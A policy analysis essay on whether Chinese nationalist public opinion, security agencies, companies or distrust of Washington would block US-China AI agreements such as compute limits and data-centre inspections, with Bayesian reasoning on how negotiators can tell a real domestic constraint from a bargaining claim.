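Beijing has already accepted American inspectors in another field, which is the best reason to doubt that accepting them for AI is politically impossible. For years it refused to let American regulators examine the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually expel those companies from American stock exchanges. On 26 August 2022 Beijing signed an agreement allowing the inspections, which took place in Hong Kong that autumn.

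That agreement met several of the conditions that should make a concession politically risky. Washington had demanded it publicly and threatened a penalty, the inspectors were American, and it came just over three weeks after Weibo users had called their government cowardly for letting Pelosi land in Taiwan. Yet there seems to have been no large nationalist campaign against it. China's securities regulator stressed that the terms bound both sides equally.

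But audit papers interest few people, and Chinese companies had a great deal to gain from keeping their American investors. A data centre is a better symbol of national strength, and the benefit to Beijing of limiting one is less obvious. The audit agreement suggests that Beijing can make inspectors acceptable when its leaders want a deal, but it doesn't show that they would want a deal that limits data centres.

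Negotiators could try to defuse the remaining anger by keeping terms secret, making them reciprocal and having China draft the text. Secrecy is the least reliable of these. Bessent described the military pledge on television a day after the meeting, although China's account had left it out. Congress would also insist on knowing how a compute limit worked. If Chinese users learned of inspections from an American news report, they would still object to the inspections and would also have reason to ask why their government had hidden them.

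Reciprocity would work better, but Washington might refuse to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres on the same terms. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, and American companies would worry about their secrets as much as Chinese companies would.

Chinese authorship may be the most practical of the three. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, called for "globally-applicable rules and standards" in October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Beijing also wants the United Nations to play the central role, so it could describe an international inspectorate as its own idea. China already hosts inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose founding treaty it helped negotiate. An inspector from such a body is much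 harder to portray as an American intruder.

### Obstacles other than public opinion

Chinese security agencies have reasons to object even to concessions that nobody on Weibo notices. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value AI safety talks partly because the talks reveal Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese intelligence officers can read this too, so they could consider shared testing methods one of the more sensitive subjects, even though these seem to carry almost no political risk at home.

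Inspectors in data centres would worry China's leaders much more. On 3 December Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. An inspector counting chips might find some of the smuggled ones, which would give Washington a reason to tighten its controls. Gulf News also reports that DeepSeek is said to be training its next models on Huawei chips. Beijing may not want Americans to learn how well those chips work or how few of them it has.

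Chinese companies would also have complaints. Alibaba and Tencent have told investors that Chinese AI laboratories will increasingly need to rely on Chinese chips. A company that had just rebuilt its systems around those chips would not welcome a cap, or outsiders studying those systems. But it could not easily defy the party, so company opposition would probably weaken or delay a cap rather than block it.

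Distrust of Washington may be the largest obstacle. The United States tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting and announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods six days after it. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington would use a compute limit to preserve that lead, or that the next American president would abandon the agreement once China had complied.

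Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP, in the article carried by TAG24, that the two governments might create a better atmosphere by discussing chip exports in separate meetings. Separating the topics could work for an incident channel or shared testing, but not for a compute limit, because computing power depends on chips.

Popular nationalists share much of this distrust, which makes the two obstacles easy to confuse. If Xi refused a compute limit, a Chinese diplomat could truthfully say that the public opposed it, even if Xi would have refused it regardless of public opinion. For the first three concessions, public opinion is probably a smaller obstacle than secrecy and the military's interests. It could be a serious obstacle to allowing inspectors, but the security agencies would have a chance to stop that proposal long before the public heard of it.

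### Telling a real constraint from a claimed one

A Chinese negotiator who says the public would never accept inspectors may be right, may be bargaining, or may be repeating his superiors' mistaken belief.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that nationalist opinion constrains Beijing on AI concessions. She expects Chinese negotiators to complain about public pressure 90 per cent of the time if it does and 80 per cent of the time if it does not. When she hears the complaint, her estimate should rise only to 53 per cent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)).

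An analyst can better judge whether nationalist opinion constrains Beijing by watching what censors and state media do. A government that wants an agreement and fears its public should try to calm people by censoring attacks on the talks and publishing articles about their benefits. Suppose the analyst expects to see such a campaign 60 per cent of the time if the constraint is real and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. Seeing one would raise her estimate that the constraint is real from 50 to 75 per cent. If state media are instead stirring up anger while diplomats complain about it, Beijing is probably seeking leverage or does not want the agreement. Anger that users express before state media take up the subject is also better evidence of a constraint than anger that follows an editorial.

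Officials in Beijing could stage a campaign to calm nationalist opinion if they knew that Americans were looking for one. But that would be an odd way to bargain, because the campaign would make the agreement easier for the public to accept and so weaken the officials' excuse for refusing it.

Negotiators can also test whether secrecy or public opinion is the main obstacle by changing the offer to address one at a time. Washington could let Beijing announce a compute limit as a Chinese proposal, with inspectors from an international body. Nationalists would have less to complain about, but the inspectors would still see the chips. Sealed devices that measured computing power without revealing anything else, if engineers could build them, would give the security agencies less to fear but look just as intrusive to nationalists on Weibo. If Beijing rejected the first change and welcomed the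 second, it would mainly be protecting secrets, while the opposite response would make concern about appearances the more likely reason.

This test cannot separate fear of the public from the leaders' own pride. Xi might dislike foreign inspectors as much as nationalist Weibo users do, and he would then ask for the same changes in wording. This may not matter much to an American negotiator, because the same changes would help in either case.

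A mistaken belief is harder to deal with. Leaders who judge the public by its angriest posts may sincerely think that a modest agreement would cause an uproar. American assurances would not persuade them, but they could test the belief themselves at little risk. State media could publish a short article about exchanging inspectors with the United States, leave the comments open for a few days and see how many people objected. Beijing could disown the article if the reaction was bad. If it refused even this test while insisting that the public would never agree, Washington would have good reason to doubt the claim.
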